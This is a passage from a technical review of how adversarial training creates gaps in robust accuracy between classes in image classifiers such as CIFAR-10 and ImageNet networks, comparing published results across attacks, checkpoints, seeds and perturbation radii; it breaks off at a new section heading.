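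Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, including a fish, a church and a parachute. Pethick and colleagues' PGD-trained network averaged 62.9% accuracy under attack but only 28.5% on its worst class, a gap of 34 points, compared with about 28 for their CIFAR-10 network. A class can therefore be weak even when the dataset has no close equivalent of CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. The images measured 160 × 160 pixels, so large gaps are not limited to tiny images.

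### Results on ImageNet

PGD training on all of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so Tian and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-50 in three stages on images perturbed with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. They tested the model with 50-step PGD, using the same radius as in training, 0.007 (about 1.8/255).

A plot of 12 randomly chosen classes shows that the gap between the best and worst grew to about 80 points during training. The measured gap across all 1,000 classes must be at least as wide, because adding classes cannot narrow it. If all 12 classes had a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 23 points.

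The comparison with standard training is much less certain. The gap was only 10 points wider than a standard network's gap on unmodified images, and with 50 test images per class, sampling error could explain the difference.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, used all 1,000 classes. They started from a ResNet-50 with standard training and fine-tuned it for 10 epochs with PGD training at radius 0.03, or about 7.7/255. They then measured the error rate of every class before and after fine-tuning:

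| Test images | Standard: mean error | Standard: standard deviation | Adversarial: mean error | Adversarial: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.9% | 15.7 points | 32.2% | 17.8 points |
| Unmodified, corrected labels | 19.4% | 12.8 points | 29.0% | 15.2 points |
| Attacked (PGD, 40 steps) | 94.1% | 4.7 points | 70.3% | 15.8 points |

The large rise under attack, from 4.7 to 15.8 points, is mostly a floor effect. The standard network classified only 5.9% of attacked images correctly, so its accuracy could not vary much between classes.

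The attack may also have been fairly weak. Xu and colleagues' standard networks on CIFAR-10 misclassified every image at a similar radius. Amerehi and Healy also trained a network with extended labels that recorded how each image had been altered. Its accuracy fell by only 6 points under the same attack, compared with 38 for the ordinary adversarially trained network. Such a small loss can mean the attack missed many adversarial examples, so a stronger attack might change the figure of 15.8 points.

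### Why the spread on unmodified images grew so little

On unmodified ImageNet images, adversarial training raised the standard deviation of accuracy across classes only slightly, from 15.7 to 17.8 points. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it more than tripled, from 2.8 to 9.2 points. Average error rose by similar amounts, 11.3 points on ImageNet and 10.4 on CIFAR-10, so a smaller overall loss of accuracy does not explain the smaller increase on ImageNet.

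One reason is that the standard ImageNet network's accuracy already varied widely between classes. When two independent effects cause differences between classes, their variances add, but their standard deviations do not. The variance rose by nearly the same amount on both datasets, 71 squared points on ImageNet and 77 on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet increase was small compared with the standard network's 245 squared points.

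The new errors were also spread fairly evenly across the ImageNet classes. If every class's error rate had risen by 11.3 points, the standard deviation would have stayed at 15.7 points. If every rate had risen by the same factor as the average, the standard deviation would have reached about 24. The measured value was 17.8, much closer to the first figure. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a proportional increase accounted for almost all of the growth in the gap.

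Fine-tuning may have contributed to this result. The network started from the standard network's weights and trained for only 10 more epochs, so it may have kept more of the original differences than a network trained from scratch would have. Sampling error does not explain the result, because removing its estimated effect leaves standard deviations of 14.7 and 16.7 points, which differ by almost as much as before.

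### Label errors

Some ImageNet photographs have wrong labels, and others show several objects but have only one label. If such images are concentrated in certain classes, those classes will seem harder than they are. Amerehi and Healy therefore repeated the test on unmodified images using ImageNet-ReaL, a set of re-assessed labels that allows more than one correct answer per image.

The standard deviation fell to 12.8 points for the standard network and 15.2 for the adversarially trained one, so the variance fell by about a third and a quarter, respectively. Label problems therefore explain a substantial part of the differences between classes, but not the increase in standard deviation after adversarial training, which was 2.5 points with the new labels and 2.1 with the old ones.

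The test changed only the labels of the test images, but wrong labels in the training set may also have made some classes harder to learn. Amerehi and Healy also don't report accuracy under attack with the new labels, so label errors could affect robust accuracy differently.

### A shared class profile on ImageNet

Largely the same classes are difficult for different robust ImageNet networks. Benz and colleagues compared five robust networks and found that their class profiles were more similar than those of the standard networks. The five were published models with different architectures, all PGD-trained against l2 perturbations of radius 3.0.

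Benz and colleagues suggest that robust networks learn similar features. A simpler possibility is that adversarial training enlarges the class differences that all networks share. The similarity between networks would then rise even if the networks differed on individual classes as much as before.

Shah and colleagues found some agreement between models under their confidence-based robustness score as well. One class was worst in three of five models, and another was best in all five. They call these classes "viaduct" and "cattail", but the codes they print belong to velvet and yellow lady's slipper in ImageNet's class list.

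### Which measures remain useful with many classes

Worst-class accuracy was 0% in seven of Ahn's eight adversarially trained networks and 1% in the other, although their average robust accuracies ranged from 15.9% to 24.3%.

The best-to-worst gap has a related problem, because it equals the best class's accuracy when the worst class scores 0%. Ahn's PGD-trained network had a gap of 65 points. A variant trained on mixtures of clean and adversarial images had a gap of 52 points, but only because its best class was less robust, as its worst class was still at 0%.

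The standard deviation also fell, from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but its ratio to average accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.86 because the average fell from 22.3% to 16.3%. Comparisons between datasets should also account for average accuracy. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks had almost the same standard deviation under PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 16.4 and 16.8 points. The ratio was twice as large on CIFAR-100 because average accuracy was half as high.

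In the distillation paper, the worst 10% of CIFAR-100 classes had an average robust accuracy of 3.2% with PGD training and 5.6% with TRADES for a ResNet-18, and 5.3% and 6.2% for a MobileNet-v2. TRADES therefore seems to help the weak classes slightly on CIFAR-100 too, although worst-class accuracy did not show this difference in the networks of Ahn or Jin and colleagues.

Sampling error still makes this average somewhat too low, and adding more classes does not help if each has only 50 or 100 test images. Researchers could avoid the bias by using half of each class's test images to identify the weakest classes and the other half to measure their accuracy.

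## How the attack and the saved checkpoint change the measured gap

Three papers give AutoAttack results at radius 8/255 for a ResNet-18-type network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. Pethick and colleagues and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* each report results for a single network, while *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the mean of five.

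| Source | Average | Worst class | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pethick and colleagues | 46.4% | 12.6% | Highest average robust accuracy |
| The distillation paper | 46.4% | 16.8% | Highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy |
| Wei and colleagues | 46.7% | 20.1% | Highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy |

The three papers report almost identical average robust accuracy, but their worst-class accuracies differ by up to 7.5 points. All three used the same attack, so the differences must come from the choice of checkpoint, other training settings and chance. Changing the attack can affect worst-class accuracy even more.

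### One network under six attacks

Tian and colleagues tested the PGD-trained network from the earlier worked example with several attacks:

| Attack | Average | Cat | Automobile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80.3% | 68.3% | 87.7% | 19.4 points |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 41.5% | 81.2% | 39.7 points |
| C&W | 57.1% | 37.7% | 79.5% | 41.8 points |
| Query-based | 56.1% | 31.4% | 77.7% | 46.3 points |
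| PGD, 20 steps | 52.2% | 25.3% | 71.6% | 46.3 points |
| Temperature-PGD (explained below) | 51.8% | 25.2% | 72.0% | 46.8 points |

The transfer attack has little effect on adversarially trained networks. It lowered the TRADES network's accuracy on cats from 71.0% to 68.0%. The 19.4-point gap in the table is therefore probably close to the PGD-trained network's gap on unmodified images.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the extra errors caused by stronger attacks are mainly in the hard classes. This clearly holds between the transfer attack and PGD, where the four hard classes lost 37 points on average and the other six lost 22. The difference is much smaller between FGSM and PGD, where the hard classes lost 14.3 points on average and the others lost 12.7. Frogs and ships lost about as much as cats. The gap still grew by 6.6 points, because cats lost 3 points more than the average class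 and automobiles lost 4 points less.

The other three networks show the same pattern. Moving from FGSM to PGD lowered accuracy on the hard classes by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points more than on the rest. The losses look more unequal as a share of the images classified correctly under FGSM. In the PGD-trained network, PGD caused errors on 39% of those cat images but only 12% of those automobile images.

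Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. Tian and colleagues' C&W attack was weaker than PGD, leaving average accuracy 5 points higher, whereas the distillation paper's C&W attack was slightly stronger than PGD. Tian and colleagues' version allowed up to 1,000 iterations and included a search for the best weight on the attack's loss, while the distillation paper's version used 30 steps of size 2/255.

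### Temperature-PGD

Ordinary PGD can miss an existing adversarial example because it follows an unhelpful gradient. Tian and colleagues addressed this with Temperature-PGD, which divides the network's class scores by a number T before the softmax converts them to probabilities.

Let *f_c* be the score of class *c* and *y* the image's true class. The gradient of cross-entropy then points in the direction

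$$-\nabla f_y+\sum_{c\neq y} w_c\,\nabla f_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{e^{f_c/T}}{\sum_{k\neq y}e^{f_k/T}}$$

This leaves out a positive factor, which has no effect because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The attack lowers the true class's score and raises a weighted sum of the other classes' scores. Ordinary PGD has T = 1. If the nine wrong classes have similar scores, they get similar weights, so the attack pushes towards all of them at once. A smaller T concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring wrong class. For two wrong classes whose scores differ by 1, the ratio of their weights is 2.7 at T = 1 and 148 at T = 1/5.

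Tian and colleagues found that the networks gave flatter probabilities for animals than for vehicles, and the flattest for deer and cats. Those two classes also lost the most when the researchers replaced PGD with Temperature-PGD in the MART and HE networks. For each network, they tried four values of 1/T from 2 to 50. These are the changes in robust accuracy, in points, at the most effective value:

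| Training method | 1/T | Cat | Deer | Automobile | Gap under PGD | Gap under Temperature-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2 | −0.1 | −2.8 | +0.4 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| TRADES | 5 | −3.2 | −5.0 | −0.6 | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| MART | 5 | −9.1 | −10.2 | −0.9 | 42.6 | 50.8 |
| HE | 50 | −16.9 | −24.9 | −7.5 | 44.8 | 54.2 |

The HE network changed most, probably because its probabilities were by far the flattest. Its average robust accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and its accuracy on cats fell from 34.5% to 17.6%.

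Temperature-PGD reverses the comparison between training methods. Under ordinary PGD, the MART and HE networks had narrower gaps than the PGD-trained network and were about 10 points more robust on cats, the weakest class. Under Temperature-PGD, both had wider gaps than the PGD-trained network. MART's advantage on cats shrank to about 1 point, and HE was almost 8 points worse than PGD training. Much of their apparent advantage on cats came from ordinary PGD's failure to find adversarial examples.

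### AutoAttack

Replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the average robust accuracy of Pethick and colleagues' PGD-trained network by 5.0 points, from 51.4% to 46.4%. Worst-class accuracy fell by 10.9 points, from 23.5% to 12.6%. The average of the two worst classes fell from 24.0% to 14.7%, so more than one class was affected.

Pethick and colleagues do not name the class that scored 12.6%. Their discussion suggests that cats and deer were the two weakest classes under PGD, one percentage point apart. Deer lost more accuracy than cats under Temperature-PGD in all four of Tian and colleagues' networks, so deer may have been the weakest class under AutoAttack.

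On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, AutoAttack also lowered worst-class accuracy more than average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy fell by 6.0 points, to 22.5%, and the average fell by 3.7 points.

The distillation paper's results for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 show a smaller drop on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Average | Worst class | Standard deviation | Standard deviation / mean |
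|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.0 points | 0.283 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.3% | 21.0% | 16.4 points | 0.332 |
| C&W | 49.0% | 19.9% | 17.2 points | 0.352 |
| AutoAttack | 46.4% | 16.8% | 17.9 points | 0.385 |

A stronger attack does not always increase the absolute spread in robust accuracy between classes. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation for the same architecture fell from 17.6 points under FGSM to 16.3 under AutoAttack. The worst 10% of classes already averaged only 5.6% under FGSM, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean still rose, from 0.61 to 0.75.

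The attack can also change which training method seems best for the worst class. In the distillation paper's CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet-18, Wei and colleagues' method for helping weak classes was 1.6 points more accurate on the worst class than Xu and colleagues' method under PGD, but 1.4 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Li and Liu report that their method's lead over its closest competitor on the worst class was 2.8 points under 100-step PGD, but 2.0 under C&W and 0.9 under AutoAttack. These differences are small enough that random variation in training could explain them.

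AutoAttack does not always give the lowest robust accuracy. For three of the 22 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the distillation paper, both average and worst-class accuracy were lower under C&W than under AutoAttack, the average by up to 2 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore add other attacks to the four in AutoAttack.

Cats are usually the weakest class, and this does not seem to depend on the attack. Shah and colleagues scored the classes in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models using the networks' confidence, without running an attack. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the models, and automobiles had the highest in 10. An image scores zero if the network misclassifies it without an attack, so the score partly reflects clean accuracy.

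### Neighbouring checkpoints

Worst-class robust accuracy can change substantially from one epoch to the next. Wei and colleagues followed a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 and found the highest average at epoch 108:

| Epoch | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 53.2% | 23.5% |
| 110 | 52.6% | 28.1% |

The checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy had a worst-class accuracy 4.6 points lower than the checkpoint from two epochs later. Between epochs 101 and 120, just after a cut in the learning rate, many neighbouring checkpoints differed by nearly 10 points in worst-class accuracy but by less than 1 point in average accuracy.

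Pethick and colleagues compared choosing the checkpoint by average accuracy with choosing it by worst-class accuracy, both measured on held-out images. Under 20-step PGD on the test images, choosing by worst-class accuracy raised the worst class from 23.5% to 28.6% and lowered the average from 51.4% to 49.1%. The test images were not used to choose the checkpoint, so the worst-class gain is probably not just luck with the held-out images.

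Pethick and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose the checkpoint using the test set itself. This can inflate the reported figure, because the chosen checkpoint may have done unusually well on those images.

Robust accuracy is usually lower at the last checkpoint than at one selected earlier in training. In Wei and colleagues' AutoAttack tests of PGD training, average accuracy fell from 46.7% at the selected checkpoint to 43.0% at the last, and worst-class accuracy fell from 20.1% to 15.5%. For TRADES, worst-class accuracy fell from 21.7% to 18.5%.

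Averaging a network's parameters over many training steps or epochs can reduce the fluctuation in worst-class robust accuracy between epochs. Wei and colleagues tested a version that skips any checkpoint whose worst-class robust accuracy is below 20% on held-out images. Neighbouring epochs then differed by less than 1 point on the worst class. Averaging changes the network being tested, so the results are not directly comparable with those of ordinary checkpoints.

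### Repeated training runs

Two training runs with the same code and settings produce different networks because the random seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the training images. Three papers report the mean and standard deviation across repeated training runs on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues used Adaptive AutoAttack, a separate attack designed to be faster than AutoAttack.

| Source | Training | Attack | Checkpoint | Runs | Average | Worst class |
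|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pethick and colleagues | PGD | PGD, 20 steps | Selected | 3 | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 2.5 |
| Wei and colleagues | PGD | AutoAttack | Selected | 5 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 20.1 ± 1.3 |
| Wei and colleagues | PGD | AutoAttack | Last | 5 | 43.0 ± 0.4 | 15.5 ± 1.8 |
| Wei and colleagues | TRADES | AutoAttack | Selected | 5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 21.7 ± 0.5 |
| Wei and colleagues | TRADES | AutoAttack | Last | 5 | 46.9 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 1.3 |
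| Lee and colleagues | TRADES | Adaptive AutoAttack | Mean of last five | 3 | 49.8 ± 0.2 | 21.3 ± 1.2 |

In every row, worst-class accuracy varied about 2 to 8 times as much as average accuracy. The average of the two worst classes was again no steadier, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points in Pethick and colleagues' runs.

Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy varied more for the worst class than for the average on other datasets. For TRADES on STL-10, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for average accuracy and 1.0 for worst-class accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.9 points, although worst-class accuracy averaged only 1.3%.

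If the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, the difference between two single networks trained in the same way has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a 7-point difference would fall just outside the usual 95% range. Narrowing that range to ±3 points would take about six runs of each method, or two of each if the standard deviation between runs is 1.3 points. These numbers are rough because each standard deviation was estimated from only three to five runs.

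Provable robustness may vary even more between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83% across ten seeds. These figures do not measure accuracy under an attack, and they are not for individual classes.

### What to report with a worst-class figure

A worst-class figure is comparable with another only if both papers give enough detail about the test and the choice of network:

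- The attack, including its radius, number of steps, step size and any restarts. "20-step PGD" is not enough, since the step size was about 0.8/255 in Tian and colleagues' comparison of attacks, 1/255 in Pethick and colleagues' tests and 2/255 in the distillation paper.
- The number of test images per class.
- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and whether the researchers applied it to test images or held-out images.
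- The number of training runs and the standard deviation between them.
- The name of the worst class and the average robust accuracy of the same network.

Researchers who combine several runs should also report how they did so. Suppose cats score 20% and deer 30% in one run, and the reverse in another. The worst class scores 20% in each run, so the mean worst-class accuracy is 20%. But if the researchers first average each class over the two runs, both classes score 25%, so the worst-class accuracy is 25%.

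## How the gap changes with the perturbation radius

Training a CIFAR-10 network at a larger radius usually widens the gap, because the strong classes gain more robust accuracy than the weak ones. Increasing the attack radius on a given network first widens the gap and then narrows it, because the network eventually fails on almost every image of every class.

The main measurements of per-class robust accuracy at several radii date from 2022 and 2023. More recent papers that vary the radius report only accuracy averaged over all classes, and those that report per-class results usually use a single radius. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, for example, limits every perturbation to 8/255.

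### Larger training radii, tested at 16/255

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. They trained each architecture at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, which gave twelve networks. They tested every network at 16/255 and 20/255 with FGSM, 20-step PGD and the C&W attack.

For ResNet-50 under FGSM at 16/255, they also published the robust accuracy of four classes:

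| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes | Class-wise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 124 |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 236 |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 315 |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 389 |

Between the smallest and largest training radii, ships gained 28.2 points, while cats lost 4.2 and deer lost 3.8. Judging by the averages, the six classes missing from the table gained about 15 points on average.

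The variance tripled, and this is enough to show that the best-to-worst gap grew too, even without the other six accuracies. For *C* classes with variance *V*, the gap must lie within these limits:

$$2\sqrt{V}\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{2C\,V}$$

For a given variance in robust accuracy across classes, the gap between the best and worst classes is smallest when half the classes are at each extreme, and largest when one class is at each extreme and the rest are halfway between. With ten classes, the gap is therefore between 2 and about 4.5 standard deviations. It was at most 50 points at a training radius of 4/255 and at least 54.6 points, the difference between ships and cats, at 16/255.

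Average robust accuracy and its variance between classes both rose with every increase in training radius, for all three architectures, all three attacks and both test radii. Ma and colleagues conclude that average robustness trades off against fairness. They report the same trend for TRADES and CIFAR-100. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the variance rises with the training radius for a linear classifier on artificial data with two normally distributed classes.

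One column of their results, the WideResNet's figures for FGSM at 20/255, is probably wrong. The figures are identical to the WideResNet's figures for PGD at 16/255 at three of the four training radii, and nearly identical at the fourth. If they were correct, raising the test radius from 16/255 to 20/255 would have lowered the WideResNet's accuracy under FGSM by 26 to 34 points, compared with only 5 to 8 for the two ResNets. The most likely explanation is a copying error, so the calculations below leave that column out.

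### Testing the trade-off claim

Variance is an absolute measure, and average accuracy changed a lot in these tests. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a less consistent picture. These are the ratios at a test radius of 16/255, calculated from the published variances and averages:

| Network | Attack | Trained at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
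| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | FGSM | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | PGD | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Under FGSM, relative inequality rose steadily with the radius only for ResNet-50, the network whose class results Ma and colleagues published. It hardly changed for the WideResNet. Under PGD, it was clearly lower at a training radius of 16/255 than at 4/255 for all three architectures.

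The variances under PGD are low at the smallest training radius partly because the networks trained at 4/255 averaged only 3% to 5% accuracy in that test, which left little room for variation.

Robust accuracy on cats and deer fell while the average rose. This is stronger evidence for a trade-off, because accuracy on these classes fell in both absolute and relative terms. If there is a trade-off, a larger training radius raises robust accuracy on most classes but lowers it on the weakest.

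But the fall may depend on the attack, because FGSM at 16/255 misses many adversarial examples that PGD finds. The ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 averaged 28.9% under FGSM but only 3.3% under PGD. If its accuracy on cats was below average under PGD, as it was under FGSM, it was below 3.3% and could not have fallen by 4.2 points. Much of the 12.0% accuracy on cats under FGSM probably came from the weakness of the attack.

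Chance may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs. A 4-point difference between two networks is within the usual run-to-run variation for the worst class. The steady decline across four networks is less likely to be due to chance, because four accuracies in random order would fall at every step only 1 time in 24.

The absolute gap also grew under PGD. For ResNet-50 at a test radius of 16/255, the variance across classes rose from 7 to 154, so the gap rose from at most about 12 points to at least 25. The paper gives no class accuracies for PGD, so it is unknown whether the weakest classes lost accuracy under that attack.

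### Larger training radii, tested at 8/255

Wei and colleagues trained eight CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks with radii from 2/255 to 16/255, then tested each network with 10-step PGD at the usual radius of 8/255. Because worst-class accuracy fluctuates between neighbouring epochs, they averaged each class's accuracy over epochs 101 to 120, when average robust accuracy was highest, and again over epochs 181 to 200, at the end of training. They plotted the class results without tabulating them.

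In the earlier period, the gap widened because the robust accuracy of the easy classes rose throughout the range of training radii, while the hard classes, especially birds, cats and deer, lost robust accuracy once the training radius exceeded 8/255.

At the end of training, by contrast, a larger training radius improved robust accuracy for every class. Wei and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. Networks trained at 8/255 lose robust accuracy on test images late in training, and those trained at a larger radius lose less. On this account, a larger radius preserves more of the network's peak robust accuracy but does not raise the peak.

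These results support part of the trade-off claim. They come from a stronger attack than FGSM, and averaging over 20 epochs removes much of the noise, though not the variation between training runs. But they show losses for hard classes only when the training radius is larger than the test radius, and only at the best checkpoints. Ma and colleagues found that robust accuracy on cats and deer fell even while the training radius was below the test radius. The weakness of FGSM could explain this difference.

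In two other papers, training beyond the test radius also did little to improve average robust accuracy. One of them, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), reports 51.7% at a training radius of 8.8/255 and 51.8% at 9.6/255, both tested at 8/255, and calls the benefit of a larger radius marginal.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) trains a PreAct ResNet-18 with two variants of adversarial training, ReBAT and RPAT++, and tests raising the training radius to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate. At the best checkpoints, the larger radius raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 and 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 and 3.4 points.

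Neither paper reports results for individual classes. An almost constant average could mean that gains on easy classes offset losses on hard ones, as Wei and colleagues found, or that accuracy changed little in every class.

Ahn's CIFAR-100 networks, described earlier, also became more unequal as the training radius grew.

### Different radii for different classes

If a large training radius harms the hard classes, a smaller one for those classes alone might help them. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving each class *k* its own radius, which they updated after every epoch:

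$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

Here *t_k* is the network's robust accuracy on the class's training images in the previous epoch, as a fraction, and ε is 8/255. With λ = 0.5, the value used for PGD training, a class with a robust accuracy of 30% on its training images gets a radius of 6.4/255, and one with 80% gets 10.4/255. During training, birds, cats, deer and dogs received radii below 8/255, and the easy classes received larger ones.

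Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rose from 20.1% to 22.8% and average accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6%. The worst-class gain is about twice the standard deviation between runs of ordinary PGD training. With TRADES, the same change raised worst-class accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 21.7% to 22.5%.

Xu and colleagues' method for helping weak classes instead enlarges the radius for those classes and gives them more weight in the loss. When Wei and colleagues tested it, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.4% at the selected checkpoint, higher than with either of the class-specific radii above, although the average was 45.9%. The extra weight alone could explain the worst class's gain, so this result does not show that a larger radius helps. Wei and colleagues argue that the larger radius mainly reduces overfitting, as in their experiment with eight training radii.

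### The weight β in TRADES

Raising β in TRADES has a similar effect to raising the training radius, because both put more emphasis on stable predictions under attack. Wei and colleagues trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 with β from 1 to 8. They averaged the class accuracies over epochs 151 to 170, when TRADES performed best.

A larger β improved robust accuracy for the easy classes and reduced their clean accuracy only slightly. For the hard classes, again mainly birds, cats and deer, it improved robust accuracy only a little and greatly reduced clean accuracy. A larger β therefore widened the differences between classes on both attacked and unmodified images.

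The worst class's robust accuracy can still improve by a useful amount. In Xu and colleagues' two architectures, raising β from 1 to 6 increased it by about 7 and 5 points, slightly less than the average gain. However, this comparison uses single networks and covers only two values of β.

Wei and colleagues also gave each class its own β, using a formula like the one for the radius. The hard classes received smaller values, so training put more weight on classifying their unmodified images correctly. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 21.7% to 23.5%, and average accuracy rose from 48.3% to 48.9%. Combining separate values of β with separate radii raised worst-class accuracy only slightly more, to 23.8%.

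### Raising both radii together

Researchers often train and test a network at the same radius. Pethick and colleagues did this at 8/255 and 12/255 with a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| | Trained and tested at 8/255 | Trained and tested at 12/255 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 51.4% | 40.5% | −10.8 |
| Robust accuracy, worst 20% of classes | 24.0% | 11.8% | −12.2 |
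| Robust accuracy, worst class | 23.5% | 9.3% | −14.2 |
| Average clean accuracy | 82.4% | 75.1% | −7.4 |
| Clean accuracy, worst class | 63.3% | 38.5% | −24.8 |

The worst class's robust accuracy was about half the average at a radius of 8/255 and less than a quarter of the average at 12/255. The gap between the two grew only from 27.9 to 31.2 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

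The change on unmodified images is much larger. The worst class fell from 19 to 37 points below the average, and because there was no attack, the test radius cannot have contributed. This is the clearest evidence that a larger training radius can harm a weak class. The class's accuracy fell by 24.8 points, well beyond the usual variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of about 5 points for this measure at 8/255.

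A different training method can raise the worst class's clean accuracy at a large training radius. When Pethick and colleagues trained at 12/255 with their own method, which samples images from weak classes more often, clean accuracy on the worst class was 57.3%. Average clean accuracy was 75.9%, slightly higher than with ordinary PGD training.

The table does not separate the effect of the training radius on robust accuracy from that of the test radius. The network trained at 12/255 was also tested at a larger radius, which would have lowered the other network's accuracy too. Separating the effects would require testing both networks at both radii.

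*SORA* (2026) reports average accuracies for faster variants of adversarial training at radii from 4/255 to 16/255. Between the smallest and largest radii, the clean accuracy of its own method, also called SORA, fell from 87.9% to 67.7%, and its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 66.9% to 27.1%. The steep fall in PGD accuracy suggests that the test radius increased with the training radius.

One of the other methods in that comparison, MultiGrad, had 0% robust accuracy at 16/255, although it classified 74.9% of unmodified images correctly. Fast training methods can fail in this way when the network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. Such a network would have no gap between classes under PGD because its accuracy would be 0% on every class, so a study of larger radii should first check that the training has worked.

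### Larger test radii

As the perturbation radius used to test a single trained network grows, the gap in robust accuracy between two classes must eventually shrink, because the weaker class's accuracy cannot fall below zero.

In Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network, robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 is 17% on cats and 67% on automobiles, so at larger radii it can fall by at most 17 points on cats and 67 on automobiles. Once accuracy on cats reaches zero, the gap equals the accuracy on automobiles and can only stay the same or shrink as the radius grows.

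The variances published by Ma and colleagues show that the gap has already narrowed at a radius of 16/255. The table combines results for their ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, with those for similar PGD-trained networks from earlier sections, all on CIFAR-10. The last two gaps in the table are upper limits calculated from the variance.

| Test radius | Average accuracy | Best-to-worst gap | Source |
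|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified images) | 83.8% | 28.7 points | Xu and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 44% to 51% | about 48 to 53 points | Four papers |
| 16/255 | 11.2% | at most 32 points | Ma and colleagues |
| 20/255 | 5.0% | at most 18 points | Ma and colleagues |

The rows come from different networks, but the differences between them are much larger than those between similar networks at 8/255. The gap probably peaks somewhere between 0 and 16/255. Locating the peak would require per-class accuracy for one adversarially trained network at several test radii, which nobody appears to have published.

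In the results of Ma and colleagues, increasing the test radius from 16/255 to 20/255 lowered the variance between classes for every network and attack, but inequality relative to the mean rose. For the ResNet-18 in the table, the standard deviation divided by the mean increased from 0.63 to 0.81. The networks classified fewer images correctly at the larger radius, and these were more concentrated in certain classes.

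Average robust accuracy can fall sharply once the test radius exceeds the training radius. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tests networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network trained at a radius of 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 73.0% at that radius and 8.4% at 0.2. With ten equally common classes and an average of 8.4%, the gap between classes can be large only if almost all the correct classifications are in one or two classes.

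At still larger radii, robust accuracy stops being a useful measure. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses an l-infinity radius of 0.125 (about 32/255) on CIFAR-10 to produce visible changes in images, and notes that perturbations this large can change an image's true class. If an attacker turns a cat into a convincing dog, the test counts a prediction of "dog" as an error even though it is correct for the new image.

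At a radius of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so every class has zero robust accuracy and the gap disappears. The only exception is a network that gives the same answer to every possible image. It would score 100% on one class and 0% on the other nine at any radius.

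## Model size, architecture and overall robustness

Larger networks usually have higher average and worst-class accuracy under attack, but the gap between the two hardly changes. In more robust networks, the differences in accuracy between classes tend to be smaller relative to the average. It is less clear whether these differences also shrink in percentage points, and nobody appears to have published per-class results for today's most robust models.

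### Small and large networks trained with the same method

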